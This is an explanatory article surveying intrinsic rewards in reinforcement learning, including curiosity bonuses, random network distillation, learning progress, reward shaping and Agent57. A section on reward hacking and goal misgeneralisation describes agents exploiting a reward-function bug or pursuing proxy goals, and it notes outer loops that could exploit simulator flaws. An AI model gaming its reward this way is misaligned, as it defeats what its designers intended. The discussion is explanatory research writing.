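# Hand-designed and learned intrinsic rewards: can an AI system learn which internal signals to use?

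## What intrinsic rewards and meta-signals are

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program learns by trial and error to maximize a numerical score, called the reward. In the simplest case the reward comes from outside the program, such as points in a game or a 1 whenever a robot reaches its charger. Since the early 1990s researchers have also built programs that compute some of the reward internally, for example as a bonus for every event the program failed to predict. These internal scores are called intrinsic rewards. They belong to a wider family of internal measurements, here called meta-signals, that control what, when and how a system learns. People nearly always choose the measurements and decide what each one does, but several lines of research try to let the system make some of those decisions.

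### Agents, policies and values

The learning program is the agent, and whatever it interacts with is its environment. At each step the agent observes the state of the environment, acts, and receives a reward. Its policy is the rule by which it picks actions: for every state, a probability for each possible action. Learning changes the policy so that the return grows, where the return is the sum of all rewards with later ones counting for less:

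G = r₁ + γr₂ + γ²r₃ + …

The discount factor γ lies between 0 and 1 and sets how much distant rewards matter. A reward function ranks all possible policies by their expected return. *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking* (2022) defines this ordering formally. A different reward function can rank the policies differently, and so change which behaviour counts as good.

A value function estimates the return that the agent can expect from each state onward. For example, in a maze where the only reward is 1 for stepping onto the exit, and γ is 0.9, the square beside the exit has a value of 1. The squares one and two steps further back have values of 0.9 and 0.81, even though the first move from either gives no reward. Most reinforcement learners learn their values from experience, but that alone does not mean they learn their rewards. In the maze, the designer sets the reward at the exit,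 and the agent's learning does not change it.

The maze also shows why an extra reward can help. Until the agent finds the exit by chance, every reward is 0, so it can't use its rewards to tell good moves from bad ones.

### Extrinsic and intrinsic reward

Zheng, Oh and colleagues (2020), in *What Can Learned Intrinsic Rewards Capture?*, draw the line by purpose. Extrinsic rewards define the task and express what the designer wants; intrinsic rewards help the agent learn. *Five Properties of Specific Curiosity You Didn't Know Curious Machines Should Have* (2022) draws it by who may change the signal. Whoever designs a learning algorithm has to take the extrinsic reward as it stands, but the intrinsic reward is part of the algorithm and open to redesign. It can be the agent's only reward, or a bonus on top of the extrinsic one:

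r = r_ext + β × r_int

The weight β determines how much the bonus counts. Suppose an agent can enter a familiar room (r_ext = 0.2, r_int = 0) or an unexplored one (r_ext = 0, r_int = 0.5).

- With β = 0.1, the familiar room yields 0.2 and the unexplored room 0.05.
- With β = 1, the familiar room yields 0.2 and the unexplored room 0.5.

The value of β therefore determines whether the same curiosity signal sends the agent exploring or leaves it where it is. Nguyen and Nguyen (2026), in *Adaptive Correlation-Weighted Intrinsic Rewards for Reinforcement Learning*, note that practitioners usually tune β by hand and keep it fixed, even though performance is very sensitive to it.

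The word "intrinsic" comes from psychology and has caused some confusion. In *Intrinsically Motivated Reinforcement Learning* (2010), Singh, Lewis and colleagues traced the term to a 1950 paper by the psychologist Harlow, whose rhesus monkeys worked for hours on mechanical puzzles without any external reward. Singh and colleagues point out that all of an animal's reward signals, including the reward for eating, arise inside it, so "inside the animal" does not distinguish intrinsic rewards from other rewards. *An information-theoretic perspective on intrinsic motivation in reinforcement learning* (2022) describes hunger as a motivation that is internal in its source but extrinsic in its purpose.

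Intrinsic rewards are more than learned predictions of food or safety. Hungry rats will sometimes explore an unfamiliar space rather than eat. Children explore very soon after birth, before they have had much chance to learn that exploring is useful, and the drive to explore does not fade as a learned association does when nothing else follows it. Singh and colleagues take this as evidence that evolution built the reward in. From their simulations, they concluded that there is no sharp computational difference between intrinsic and extrinsic rewards, which differ in how directly the behaviour contributes to reproductive success. For machines, a looser definition is good enough in practice. An intrinsic reward is a score the agent computes internally and learns from, alongside or instead of the extrinsic reward.

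### What a meta-signal can do

An AI system can use an internal measurement as a reward, as a filter on the data it learns from, or as a switch between modes. Prediction error, the gap between what a system expected and what it then observed, can be used in all three ways. As a reward, it shifts the agent's policy towards surprising places. As a filter, it selects the data to learn from. For example, an agent with prioritised experience replay, a technique from 2016, stores its past steps and relearns most often from those where its value estimate was furthest off. As a switch, it makes the system explore or plan when the error is high and lets it act on what it already knows when the error is low.

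*Why AI systems don't learn and what to do about it* (Dupoux, LeCun and Malik, 2026) gives animal examples of all three uses. Infants attend to visual sequences of intermediate complexity, which filters their input towards what they can learn from. During sleep, the brain changes mode by shutting off the senses and muscles and replaying memories. The paper lists the reward use under "Loss/Reward Modulation", which also includes changes to the speed of learning, such as the critical periods when a young brain is especially plastic. The AI systems it lists include a 2017 controller that chose, based on the task's difficulty, whether to simulate the future in a world model or react at once.

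When a signal is used as a reward, training pushes the policy towards any behaviour that increases the signal, whether or not that behaviour is useful. Using the signal as a filter or a switch does not by itself create that pressure, but it can fail in other ways. A bad filter removes data the system needs, and a bad switch makes the system plan when it should act.

Dupoux and colleagues also sort meta-signals by where they come from:

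- Epistemic signals come from monitoring the system's own processing: confidence, prediction error, novelty, how much it has just learned.
- Somatic signals come from the body: energy level, pain, arousal.
- Species-specific signals are features of the environment for which evolution supplied a ready-made detector, such as a direct gaze, a dominance display, a looming object or a drop.

A signal's source does not determine its use. Pain acts as a switch by interrupting whatever plan an animal was following, but it can also produce lasting learning from a single event. Hunger sharpens the detection of food and increases exploration. Some of the detectors are very simple. Infants' preference for faces, for example, comes down to a preference for a dark T shape on a white background. Dupoux and colleagues think this simplicity would make it relatively easy for such signals to emerge from a learning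 process. A language model has no body, so only epistemic signals are available without adding anything, though the designer of a robot or a simulated animal can add a battery level or a hunger variable.

### Inner and outer loops

A system that learns its signals as well as its behaviour must learn on two timescales. The inner loop is the learning an agent does within one lifetime, from its starting policy to the end of training. A lifetime usually contains many episodes, each a single attempt at the task. The slower outer loop changes the reward or the learning rule across many lifetimes or updates. Zheng and colleagues write θ for the parameters of the policy and η for those of the intrinsic reward. The inner loop updates θ to earn more of the reward that η defines, while the outer loop adjusts η so that agents learning from that reward do better.

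The outer criterion defines what counts as "better." Zheng and colleagues use the lifetime return, the total extrinsic reward an agent collects over its whole training life, including the early episodes. An agent that earns nothing while searching in its first episodes can still end up with a higher lifetime return, but the search would count as a loss under a criterion that scores each episode separately.

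Dupoux and colleagues compare the inner loop to an animal's development and the outer loop to evolution. Each simulated life gives the outer loop only one data point, so they expect that an outer loop on this scale would need millions of them. Today people do most of the outer loop's work. One team tries a reward, looks at the result and publishes it, and then another team tries a variant.

### Four things a system could learn

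The claim that a system "learned its own reward" can mean four quite different things, and they hand over very different amounts of control.

The least ambitious approach is to learn to estimate a signal that people have chosen. *Curiosity and Metacognition* (Desvaux, Abdelghani and colleagues, 2026) describes a robot whose prediction module learns to anticipate the sensory results of its movements, such as what it will see after moving a leg. Another module tracks how the prediction errors change across different kinds of movement and gives a reward proportional to the decrease in error, called learning progress. The robot learns where its progress is fastest, and its interests shift as it masters one activity after another, but the rule that progress is rewarded stays fixed.

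A system can also learn the weight. Nguyen and Nguyen replace the fixed β with a small neural network that outputs a weight for each state, so that the reward becomes

r = r_ext + α × β(s) × r_int

They train this network to make the weighted bonus correlate with the extrinsic return that follows, so that curiosity counts for more in states that precede success. On MiniGrid, a set of small grid-world tasks with rare rewards, they report faster and more stable learning than with fixed weights. People still choose the curiosity signal, the overall strength α, the range of β and the correlation objective.

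Under that objective, the later return is 0 in every state until the agent finds extrinsic reward, so there is nothing to correlate with, and the only remaining training term pulls β back to a reference value. The learned weight therefore adds least before the first reward, which is when exploration matters most. Correlation is also a weak guide to usefulness, because a state next to the goal precedes high returns whether or not curiosity helped the agent get there.

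Learning the form of a reward goes further, because nobody specifies "novelty" or "prediction error" at all. Zheng and colleagues used a recurrent neural network, which carries a memory from step to step, to compute the reward from the agent's whole history. Whether the network rewards novelty or something else depends on what helped earlier agents, as measured by lifetime return, a measure the designers still chose.

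The last thing the system could learn is the criterion, meaning what a good reward is for. Almost nobody attempts this. Even Dupoux and colleagues, who want machines to take over data selection, curriculum and update rules, keep a handcrafted fitness function in the outer loop.

Liu and van der Schaar (2025), in *Truly Self-Improving Agents Require Intrinsic Metacognitive Learning*, find much the same division of labour in agents built on language models. Voyager, an agent that plays Minecraft, tracks its skills and picks its own next task, but its designers wrote its method of acquiring skills. The paper also considers the objection that an agent's reflection on its learning may not be its own if a person programmed it to reflect. It answers that this depends on who makes the decisions during learning. That seems a reasonable test, and it can be applied separately to each of the four parts.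 In Nguyen and Nguyen's system, people control everything except the weight, which the agent controls.

### The regress of criteria

A learned signal can be good or bad, so there must be a criterion for evaluating it. If people fix that criterion, the system has not learned everything. If the system learns it too, the criterion can also be good or bad, and evaluating it requires another criterion.

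Kirsch and Schmidhuber (2022) argue in *Eliminating Meta Optimization Through Self-Referential Meta Learning* that meta-learning, the automated search for learning algorithms, only moves human design up one level, because someone has to design the search. They tried to avoid this with a neural network that rewrites all of its own weights, including those that govern the rewriting. No outer algorithm determines how the network changes. A scheduler keeps many versions of the network and gives more running time to those with better results.

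A randomly initialised network learned to choose between two levers, one giving a reward of 1 and the other 0, after around 40 self-modifications. This was no better than plain hill climbing with random changes. On a pole-balancing task, it improved faster than hill climbing and kept the pole balanced for about 100 steps. Kirsch and Schmidhuber acknowledge that these problems are tiny. The scheduler also ranks versions of the network by their average reward from the task, so the network controls how it changes itself but not how improvement is measured. Kirsch and Schmidhuber leave open whether the scheduler is a minimal outer optimiser after all.

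In nature, the regress of criteria for judging rewards ends with reproduction. Animals don't need to compute their own fitness, because some simply leave more offspring than others. In a simulation, someone has to write the final criterion, and Singh and colleagues do this with an explicit fitness function that scores each agent's life. A fixed criterion is not obviously a defect, since it gives people one place to state what they want, but any mistake they make there will shape every reward the outer loop finds.

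### Reward hacking and goal misgeneralisation

Reward hacking means scoring well on a reward in a way its designer did not intend. *Modification-Considering Value Learning for Reward Hacking Mitigation in RL* (2026) counts a change of policy as a hack if it raises the expected return under the reward the agent observes but lowers it under the reward the designer meant. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (2016) gives the example of an agent that gets an enormous score by exploiting a buffer overflow in its reward function, a bug that lets data spill into neighbouring memory. The paper also warns that a learned reward function with many inputs can be hacked if it takes absurdly high values along even one of them.

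Goal misgeneralisation means pursuing, in new situations, a goal that matched the reward only in training. An agent trained in mazes whose exit is always in the top right corner may learn to head for that corner, and will then still go there when someone moves the exit. The reward was correct all along, but the agent now fails to earn it, whereas an agent that hacks its reward earns a lot of it. *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (2019) describes a related gap for trained systems that run their own optimisation process. Programmers specify the training objective, but they do not directly specify the objective the trained system ends up with.

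Both failures can occur in more places when the intrinsic reward is learned. The policy can exploit flaws in the learned reward, and the outer loop can exploit flaws in the criterion, for example by finding a reward that leads agents to a bug in the simulator. A reward that helped in every training environment may also mislead agents in a new one. Dupoux and colleagues see a precedent in animals, whose internal signals served reproduction well enough in the environments that shaped them but can lead to addiction or self-harm in environments that differ.

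## Hand-written signals for confusion, importance and competence

Researchers have written formulas for how confused a learning system is, how important an event is and how competent the system is becoming. Any learned signal has to outperform these formulas, which are still the norm. Dupoux and colleagues wrote in March 2026 that engineers design separate loss and reward functions for each component of a model, then combine the components using recipes found by trial and error. The best-known formulas all work in some settings, but in others they give high scores to things their designers never wanted.

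### Confusion as prediction error

In 1991 the computer scientist Jürgen Schmidhuber proposed rewarding an agent wherever it predicts badly. The agent trains a world model, a network that takes the current state s and an action a and predicts the next state s′. Bhaskara and Wang (2026), in *Curiosity-Critic*, write the reward as the distance between the prediction and what actually happened:

r_int = ‖prediction(s, a) − s′‖

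The model keeps learning, so a place stops paying once the agent knows it well, and the agent moves on.

Camera images make this harder. *Curiosity-driven Exploration by Self-supervised Prediction* (Pathak, Agrawal and colleagues, 2017) gives the example of an agent watching leaves in a breeze. The agent can never predict the position of every leaf in the next frame, so its prediction error stays high and it stays curious about leaves that have no effect on it.

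Their solution was to predict a learned summary of the image, φ(s), rather than the image itself. To learn the summary, they trained an inverse model, which looks at the summaries of two consecutive images and guesses which action the agent took in between. Leaves don't help with that guess, so the summary has no reason to include them. Another network, the forward model, takes the current summary and the action and predicts the next summary, φ̂(s′). The reward is the forward model's squared error, with a scaling factor η:

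r_int = (η/2) × ‖φ̂(s′) − φ(s′)‖²

Pathak and colleagues tested this curiosity module in a nine-room maze in VizDoom, a research version of the shooter game Doom. The agent received a reward of 1 for finding a vest and 0 otherwise. When it started 350 steps from the vest, the agent without curiosity never found it, and neither did an agent rewarded for its error in predicting raw pixels. With the module, the agent reached a perfect score in 66% of runs, presumably two out of three, since they ran each method three times. From a closer starting room, the agent with the module still did well when they replaced 40% of its view with white noise, while the pixel-predicting agent did much worse.

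The module's reward can also run out. In Super Mario Bros., an agent rewarded only for curiosity learned to cross more than 30% of the first level. When Pathak and colleagues moved it to the third level without further training, it covered an average distance of 319. After more curiosity-only training there, the average fell to 97.5. The agent had reached an obstacle it couldn't pass and could already predict everything before it, so it earned almost no reward and its policy gradually got worse.

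In *Large-Scale Study of Curiosity-Driven Learning*, Burda, Edwards and colleagues (2018) tested curiosity as the only reward in 54 environments, 48 of them Atari games. They also hid the end-of-game signal, because in many games an incentive to stay alive is already a strong hint about how to score. The curious agent scored more points than a random agent in 75% of the Atari games with inverse-model features, and in 70% with features from an untrained random network. In Breakout, for example, the agent learned to keep the ball in play because a half-demolished wall of bricks is harder to predict than the fresh wall that appears after a lost game.

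Burda and colleagues suspect that curious agents score well partly because game designers lay out levels so that seeing something new tends to coincide with earning points. In games where the two don't coincide, a curious agent can do worse than a random one. The high scores are therefore weak evidence of how curious agents would perform in environments that weren't designed to be fun.

### The noisy television

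An agent that earns reward for prediction error should keep watching a television showing static, because the next frame stays unpredictable however long the agent watches. Burda and colleagues had not seen this problem in their games, so they built an environment to produce it.

Their agent started in one room of a nine-room 3D maze and received a reward of 1 for reaching the farthest room. It could move forward, turn left, turn right or do nothing. It never found the goal without a curiosity bonus, but with one it typically learned to reach the goal every time. They then added a television to the maze and an action that changed the channel at random.

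The television drastically slowed learning with both inverse-model features and random features, but some agents learned to reach the goal consistently after enough training. This result is milder than the usual account, in which the agent watches the television forever.

The inverse-model features had worked despite white noise in the VizDoom maze, but the agent's actions did not affect that noise. The television changes when the agent presses the button, so the screen helps to identify the agent's action, and training can favor features that include it.

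### Random network distillation

A follow-up by some of the same researchers removed chance from the prediction problem. Burda, Edwards and colleagues (2018), in *Exploration by Random Network Distillation*, list four reasons why a prediction error can be high:

- The predictor has seen few similar examples.
- The outcome is random.
- The predictor lacks necessary information, or is too simple to fit the answer.
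- Training has failed to find the best predictor available.

Only a lack of similar examples indicates novelty. In random network distillation (RND), a network f with random, frozen weights turns each observation x into a list of numbers. A predictor network f̂ then learns to reproduce those numbers, and its error is the bonus:

r_int = ‖f̂(x) − f(x)‖²

The observation alone determines the correct answer, and the designer can make the predictor powerful enough to match it. Random outcomes, missing information and limited capacity therefore no longer raise the error, though training can still fail to find the best predictor.

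An agent with RND averaged 8,152 points on Montezuma's Revenge, an Atari game whose rewards lie hundreds of steps apart. The same learner averaged 2,497 without a bonus, and an average human scores 4,753. An agent rewarded for forward-model error averaged only 400 and ended up walking back and forth between two rooms. The game sometimes repeated the agent's previous action at random, so near a doorway the agent could never predict which room it would be in next, an unintended case of the noisy-television problem.

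Once the RND agent had collected all the points it could reliably get, it often started doing dangerous things, such as jumping back and forth over a moving skull. Burda and colleagues suggest that the bonus for such moments stays high because they are hard to reach and so remain rare in the agent's experience. The agent also planned badly over long stretches. To finish the first level, it has to save two keys for the last two doors instead of using them earlier for rewards, and it rarely found this strategy.

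*Self-supervised network distillation* (2023) adds that RND depends on a good random initialisation and that its bonus disappears as the predictor generalises to states the agent has hardly visited. Newer methods use RND as the baseline to beat. *BYOL-Explore* (2022) used one prediction loss to train both the world model and the curious policy, and reported better results than RND and Pathak's module on the ten Atari games that are hardest to explore. *Exploration by Random Distribution Distillation* (2025) samples the target's output from a normal distribution instead of keeping it fixed, to make the bonus more consistent.

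### Learning progress as the repair

Schmidhuber had already proposed a different repair in 1991, which was to reward learning progress:

r_int = error before learning − error after learning

Suppose an agent can visit three areas and train its world model in each of them.

| Area | Error before | Error after | Reward for error | Reward for progress |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Mastered | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0 |
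| Learnable | 0.60 | 0.40 | 0.60 | 0.20 |
| Pure noise | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0 |

The agent goes to the noise if its reward is the error, but rewarding progress instead sends it to the learnable area, which it leaves once the error there stops falling.

Oudeyer, Kaplan and Hafner (2007), in *Intrinsic Motivation Systems for Autonomous Mental Development*, applied this idea to a robot dog on a baby's play mat, with toys it could bite or hit. Errors from biting a toy and from waving a leg are not comparable, so a drop from one to the other isn't progress. The robot therefore divided its experience into regions as it went along and tracked the error in each one separately. Desvaux and colleagues explain that it chose activities partly at random, which gave it a chance to discover new sources of progress. It moved from simple activities to more complex ones in an order that nobody had programmed.

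Learning progress is hard to measure in large neural networks. In 2017 Pathak and colleagues wrote that nobody knew a computationally feasible way to measure it. Interest in learning progress has since returned. *Beyond Noisy-TVs* (2025) rewards the agent for improvement in its model, but still calls robust exploration around noisy televisions an open problem.

Bhaskara and Wang compared several of these signals in a purpose-built grid world of 30 by 30 cells, where each cell shows a pattern of 200 black or white pixels. Each cell in one half keeps the same pattern, while each cell in the other half shows a new random pattern at every visit. The agent starts at the boundary, on the random side, and moves for 35,000 steps while its world model learns to predict each cell's pattern. The table gives the model's average final error on the learnable half over five runs.

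| Intrinsic reward | Final error |
| --- | --- |
| Prediction error | 7.11 |
| RND on the pixel pattern | 6.84 |
| Bonus for rarely visited cells | 5.59 |
| One-step learning progress | 2.94 |
| None (random movement) | 2.35 |
| RND on the agent's position | 2.22 |
| Error minus a learned noise floor | 1.86 |
| Error minus the true noise floor | 1.74 |

RND avoided the trap only when its input was the agent's position. With pixels as input, every burst of static was a new observation, and the agent got stuck almost as badly as with plain prediction error.

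One-step learning progress did worse than moving at random. Bhaskara and Wang attribute this to the use of a single sample, which makes the estimate very noisy. Another possible cause is that their formula measures the error before and after a training step on the same observed pattern. Training on a random pattern makes the model slightly better at that pattern, so the agent can be rewarded for noise even though it has learned nothing about what it will see on the next visit. Oudeyer's robot averaged its errors over many experiences, which reduces both problems.

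Bhaskara and Wang's own signal adds up progress over the whole of training. Suppose the error on one cell falls from 0.60 to 0.40, then to 0.25, then to 0.10. The three improvements sum to 0.50, which is simply the first error minus the last. The total improvement still to come on a cell is therefore its current error minus the error that will remain at the end of training, the noise floor:

r_int = current error − estimated noise floor

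In the three-area example, if the floor is 0.01 for the mastered area and 0.90 for the noise, both earn 0. The learnable area earns 0.59 if its floor is 0.01.

A separate network, the critic, learns to estimate the floor from the error that remains after each training step. Estimating the floor is easier than predicting the pattern. On the noisy cells, the critic came within 5% of the true floor after about 400 steps. If its estimate is too low, the agent keeps returning to the noise, which gives the critic more data and corrects the mistake. An estimate that is too high isn't directly corrected this way, because it keeps the agent away from where it would collect the data.

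The final error was about 21% lower than with random movement. Random movement is a strong baseline because the grid has no obstacles, so an agent moving at random easily reaches the learnable half. Bhaskara and Wang have not yet tested the method in a larger environment.

### Importance: what to replay and remember

An importance signal usually works as a filter. In prioritised replay, which Schaul, Quan and colleagues (2016) introduced in *Prioritized Experience Replay*, the signal is the temporal-difference error, the gap between the agent's value estimate for a state and a better estimate one step later:

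δ = r + γV(s′) − V(s)

The probability of drawing stored step i for replay is

P(i) = pᵢ^α / Σₖ pₖ^α, where pᵢ = |δᵢ| + a small constant

The exponent α sets how strongly the errors affect which steps the agent replays. If the memory holds three steps with errors of 2.0, 0.5 and 0.1, the agent replays them about 77%, 19% and 4% of the time with α = 1, and equally often with α = 0. Schaul and colleagues reported that replaying steps according to their errors beat equal replay on 41 of 49 Atari games. They also had to make the updates smaller for steps that the agent replays often, because replaying surprising steps more often gives a distorted picture of how often surprises happen.

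Noise causes trouble here too. If a slot machine pays 1 half the time and nothing otherwise, the correct value of a pull is 0.5, and the error remains 0.5 on every pull even after the agent has learned that value. The agent will therefore keep restudying outcomes it can't learn to predict. But because the error is used only to select what the agent studies, this wastes training time without rewarding the agent for pulling the lever.

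Agents built on language models need a way to rank events described in words. *Generative Agents* (Park, O'Brien and colleagues, 2023) simulated a small town of 25 characters, each with a written log of its observations. A language model scored each new entry from 1 to 10, where 1 meant something as mundane as brushing teeth and 10 something like a break-up. The program used this score, together with how recent and relevant each memory was, to choose which memories to show the model. When the scores of recent events added up to more than 150, the character paused to reflect, drawing general conclusions from its memories. Either 19 events scored 8 or 51 events scored 3 would be enough to trigger this.

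The language model estimated the importance of each event, but people wrote the scale, the examples and the threshold. The model also scores an event when it happens, before anyone knows what will matter later, so a remark about where someone left a key would probably get a 2 even if the whole story later depends on it. Park and colleagues tested their design by removing whole components, such as reflection and planning, so their results don't show how much the importance score contributed.

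*Use and Disuse* (Zeng, Liu and colleagues, October 2026) describes an agent memory without importance scores. The agent, Hippocam, keeps track of its current purposes, with smaller ones nested inside larger ones. When it finishes with a purpose, a language model replaces the detailed messages with a summary of results and lessons. Later rounds summarise the older summaries, so an experience that the agent never uses loses detail each time. When the agent recalls an old experience, the next round summarises it alongside new evidence, which can strengthen or correct it. The original messages stay in storage, and the agent can reach them by opening the summaries level by level.

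Zeng and colleagues compared Hippocam with six other memory systems, all running on the same language model. Hippocam scored 88.7% on a test that switches back and forth between tasks, while the best of the other six scored 50.4%. On simulated science experiments, Hippocam scored 81.9% and two of the others did better, the best scoring 91.9%.

This does not clearly show that use is a better signal than an importance score. When Zeng and colleagues stopped telling the summariser about the agent's current purpose, the share of irrelevant filler it kept rose from 14% to 63%, and the score on the task-switching test fell by 23 points. Much of the selection therefore depends on a language model judging what the current purpose requires. That is still a judgement of importance, although the model makes it later and without giving a number. The main experiments also don't directly compare Hippocam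 with a version that adds importance scores.

### Competence: success rates and drives

Desvaux and colleagues distinguish exploration that improves a world model from exploration in which the agent sets itself goals and practises them. For an agent that sets its own goals, success rates can take the place of prediction errors:

progress on a goal = |recent success rate − earlier success rate|

*CURIOUS* (Colas, Fournier and colleagues, 2019) used this signal in a simulated robot arm that could reach for places or push, lift and stack cubes. The robot chose each type of goal more often when its success rate on that type was changing, with some random choices mixed in. Some cubes were out of reach, which made the goals involving them impossible. When there were many such goals, choosing by progress beat choosing at random because the robot wasted less practice on them. The formula uses the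 size of the change, so the robot also practices a type of goal more when its success rate falls, which helps it recover skills it has started to forget.

People seem to do something similar. Desvaux and colleagues cite a 2021 experiment in which participants freely chose among tasks. They used information about their own competence to avoid easy tasks, and the models that best explained their choices included learning progress.

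Success rates are slow to measure, however. Suppose a robot succeeds at a goal exactly half the time and isn't improving. Its measured rate over ten attempts will typically be off by about 16 percentage points, and the difference between two blocks of ten by about 22, so the robot can easily mistake luck for progress. A goal with no successes so far also shows zero progress, whether it is impossible or just needs more practice. MAGELLAN, a system from 2025, instead tries to predict progress on goals with the help of a language model.

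The German psychologist Dietrich Dörner treated competence as a need, like hunger. In his Psi theory, an agent has bodily needs, a need for contact with others, and needs for certainty and competence. Each need has a level and a target, and the agent feels an urge to act when the level falls below the target:

urge = target level − current level

Correct predictions raise certainty and surprises lower it, while successes raise competence and failures lower it. When certainty is low, an agent with high competence will explore, but one with low competence will tend to retreat to what it knows. To see whether a Psi program behaved like people, Dörner and his colleagues had the program and human volunteers play the same game, in which a robot on a simulated island searches for valuable objects and has to keep itself supplied. This comparison doesn't show whether the two drives help a machine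 learn.

One weakness of using the level of competence as a learning signal is that a robot can refill its competence by repeating an easy goal it already achieves 98% of the time. It can also refill its certainty by staying among familiar objects. Learning progress would give almost no reward for repeating the same goal. The pull towards easy goals may be an advantage when modelling people, since they sometimes retreat to easy tasks after a failure.

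### When a bonus changes which behaviour is best

Even a bonus that measures the right thing changes the reward, because the agent optimises the sum of the bonus and the original reward. Suppose an agent can either reach a goal worth 1 in ten steps, which ends the episode, or watch a noisy television that gives a prediction error of 0.9 at every step. With a discount factor of 0.99 and no time limit, the goal is worth about 0.91 and watching forever is worth 90β, where β is the weight on the bonus. If we ignore any bonus earned on the way to the goal, watching is the better policy whenever β is above about 0.01, so an agent that learns to watch has learned correctly from the reward it was given.

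Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, worked out which bonuses avoid this problem. They start with a potential Φ, a number attached to every state, and pay the agent for changes in it:

F = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

By the theorem, adding F to the reward never changes which policies are optimal. Suppose γ = 1 and the agent passes through states with potentials 2, 5, 3 and 0. It receives bonuses of 3, −2 and −3, which total −2. The middle potentials cancel, so the total depends only on the first and last states. If every episode ends at a potential of 0, the total is minus the starting potential whatever the agent does, so the bonus doesn't change how policies rank. The agent therefore gains nothing by going around in a circle. The same argument works with discounting.

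They also proved that any bonus without this form changes the optimal policy in some environment, so a designer who knows nothing about the environment in advance can't rule out such a change.

Ordinary curiosity bonuses don't have this form. They reward an agent for being in a surprising place and subtract nothing when it leaves, so the rewards don't cancel. They also depend on more than the state, because an agent gets a high bonus on its first visit to a room and a low one on its hundredth. *Potential-Based Reward Shaping For Intrinsic Motivation* (Forbes, Gupta and colleagues, 2024) points out that the earlier theory didn't cover such bonuses, which are often trainable functions themselves.

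A curiosity bonus that fades to zero as the agent learns eventually leaves only the extrinsic reward. This is a common defence of curiosity, but it doesn't hold for prediction error, which stays high when the agent watches a television showing unpredictable images. A bonus can also fade too early, as RND's can, and leave the agent without guidance.

*BAMDP Shaping* (2024) extends the theorem to curiosity by letting the potential depend on the agent's whole history. The prediction error becomes the potential, and the agent receives only changes in it as reward. If the error is 0.1 in the corridor and 0.9 in front of the television, the agent gets 0.8 for turning towards the screen, roughly zero for watching, and −0.8 for turning away. It may still glance at the television, but it can't keep accumulating reward by doing so.

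Forbes and colleagues leave the curiosity bonus unchanged during the episode and, as *Action-Dependent Optimality-Preserving Reward Shaping* (2025) explains, subtract the accumulated total at the last step. In two small test worlds, a cliff walk and a room with a locked door, this stopped the agent from settling on a suboptimal policy and could also speed up training. *Potential-Based Intrinsic Motivation* (2024) extends the proof to bonuses that depend on almost anything, as long as episodes end and the bonus at each step doesn't depend on the agent's later actions.

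The guarantee applies to an agent that has already found an optimal policy. It doesn't ensure that the agent will find one faster, or at all. Cancelling bonuses at the end is a particular problem in long episodes. With a discount factor of 0.99, cancelling a bonus of 1 earned 1,000 steps earlier takes a deduction of about 23,000, which is hard to learn from. This method also needs a last step, but Burda and colleagues found that RND explored more rooms when its bonus carried on across game overs. Designers who want that kind of exploration have to adjust the bonus's weight instead, either by hand or, as in DeepMind's Agent57 (2020), by letting the system choose from a fixed set of weights while it trains.

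## Agent57, MAGELLAN and Absolute Zero: learned choice under a fixed measure

Agent57 learns how much weight to give its curiosity reward, MAGELLAN learns which goals are worth practising, and Absolute Zero writes its own training problems. In each system, people wrote the measure that guides the choice. Training drives the system towards whatever scores well on that measure, so the measure's details affect what the system learns.

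### Agent57's family of policies

Badia, Piot and colleagues (2020), in *Agent57*, wanted one agent that could play all 57 games of a standard Atari benchmark. Some of these games need far more exploration than others, so no single curiosity weight suits them all. They started from an earlier agent, Never Give Up (NGU), whose curiosity signal multiplies two kinds of novelty:

r_int = novelty within the episode × novelty over the whole of training

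The first factor compares what the agent sees with a memory of the current episode, which is cleared before the next one. The second comes from random network distillation (RND), and the program keeps it between 1 and 5. Because the second factor never drops below 1, the agent still earns a reward for visiting different places within an episode after the RND error has faded.

The agent learns 32 policies at once, each with its own curiosity weight β and discount factor γ. They range from a policy with β = 0 and γ = 0.9999, which learns from points alone, to one with β = 0.3 and γ = 0.99. A point 1,000 steps away counts for 0.90 when γ = 0.9999 and for 0.00004 when γ = 0.99. Badia and colleagues gave the policies with higher β shorter horizons because curiosity rewards arrive at almost every step, while points can be hundreds of actions apart. All 32 policies learn from one shared store of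 experience, so an episode played by a policy with high β can also improve the policy with β = 0.

A large β can make an agent avoid the goal. Badia and colleagues showed this in a room of 15 by 15 squares, empty except for a coin that gives a reward of 1 and ends the episode. With β = 0, the best policy is to walk straight to the coin. With a large β, the best policy is to avoid the coin and visit all the other squares, because the agent can't visit new squares after taking the coin.

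NGU estimated the value of both kinds of reward with a single network, and as the largest β in the family grew, even its β = 0 policy struggled to fetch the coin. Agent57 estimates them with two separate networks and adds the results:

Q = Q_ext + β × Q_int

Here Q is the return the agent can expect after taking a particular action. In Surround, a game where the player tries to trap an opponent's snake, this change raised the score from a random player's to nearly the maximum.

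### The bandit that picks a policy

At the start of each episode, NGU chose one of its policies at random. Agent57 uses a multi-armed bandit algorithm instead, a standard method for deciding which of several slot machines to play when nobody knows their payouts. Each "machine" is one of the 32 policies, and policy j gets the score

score(j) = mean return of its recent episodes + 1/√(number of its recent episodes)

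The second term favours policies with few recent trials. Agent57 plays 256 copies of the game in parallel, each with its own bandit. In half the episodes the bandit picks the policy with the highest score, and in the other half it picks at random. The bandit uses only the last 160 episodes, since a policy that did badly early in training may do well later.

The return in this formula is the undiscounted sum of the points in one episode, without any curiosity reward. If the curiosity reward were included, the bandit would favour large weights simply because they make the total bigger. For example, if an episode brings 10 points and a curiosity reward of 100 before weighting, the combined reward is 10 with β = 0 and 40 with β = 0.3, although the agent did exactly the same things.

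Points per episode are still an imperfect guide. Until the agent scores, every policy has the same average, and the bandit spreads its choices about evenly, much as NGU did. The bandit therefore adds little before the first reward, like Nguyen and Nguyen's learned weight. It also gives no credit to an episode that earns nothing but reaches a room where other policies later learn to score, whereas the lifetime return would count those later points.

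### Results on Atari, with and without the bandit

Badia and colleagues put all games on a common scale:

human-normalised score = (agent − random player) / (human − random player)

Agent57 was the first deep reinforcement learning agent to score above 100% on all 57 games. NGU did so on 51 games, as did MuZero, which plans with a learned model. R2D2, the agent NGU was based on, did so on 52.

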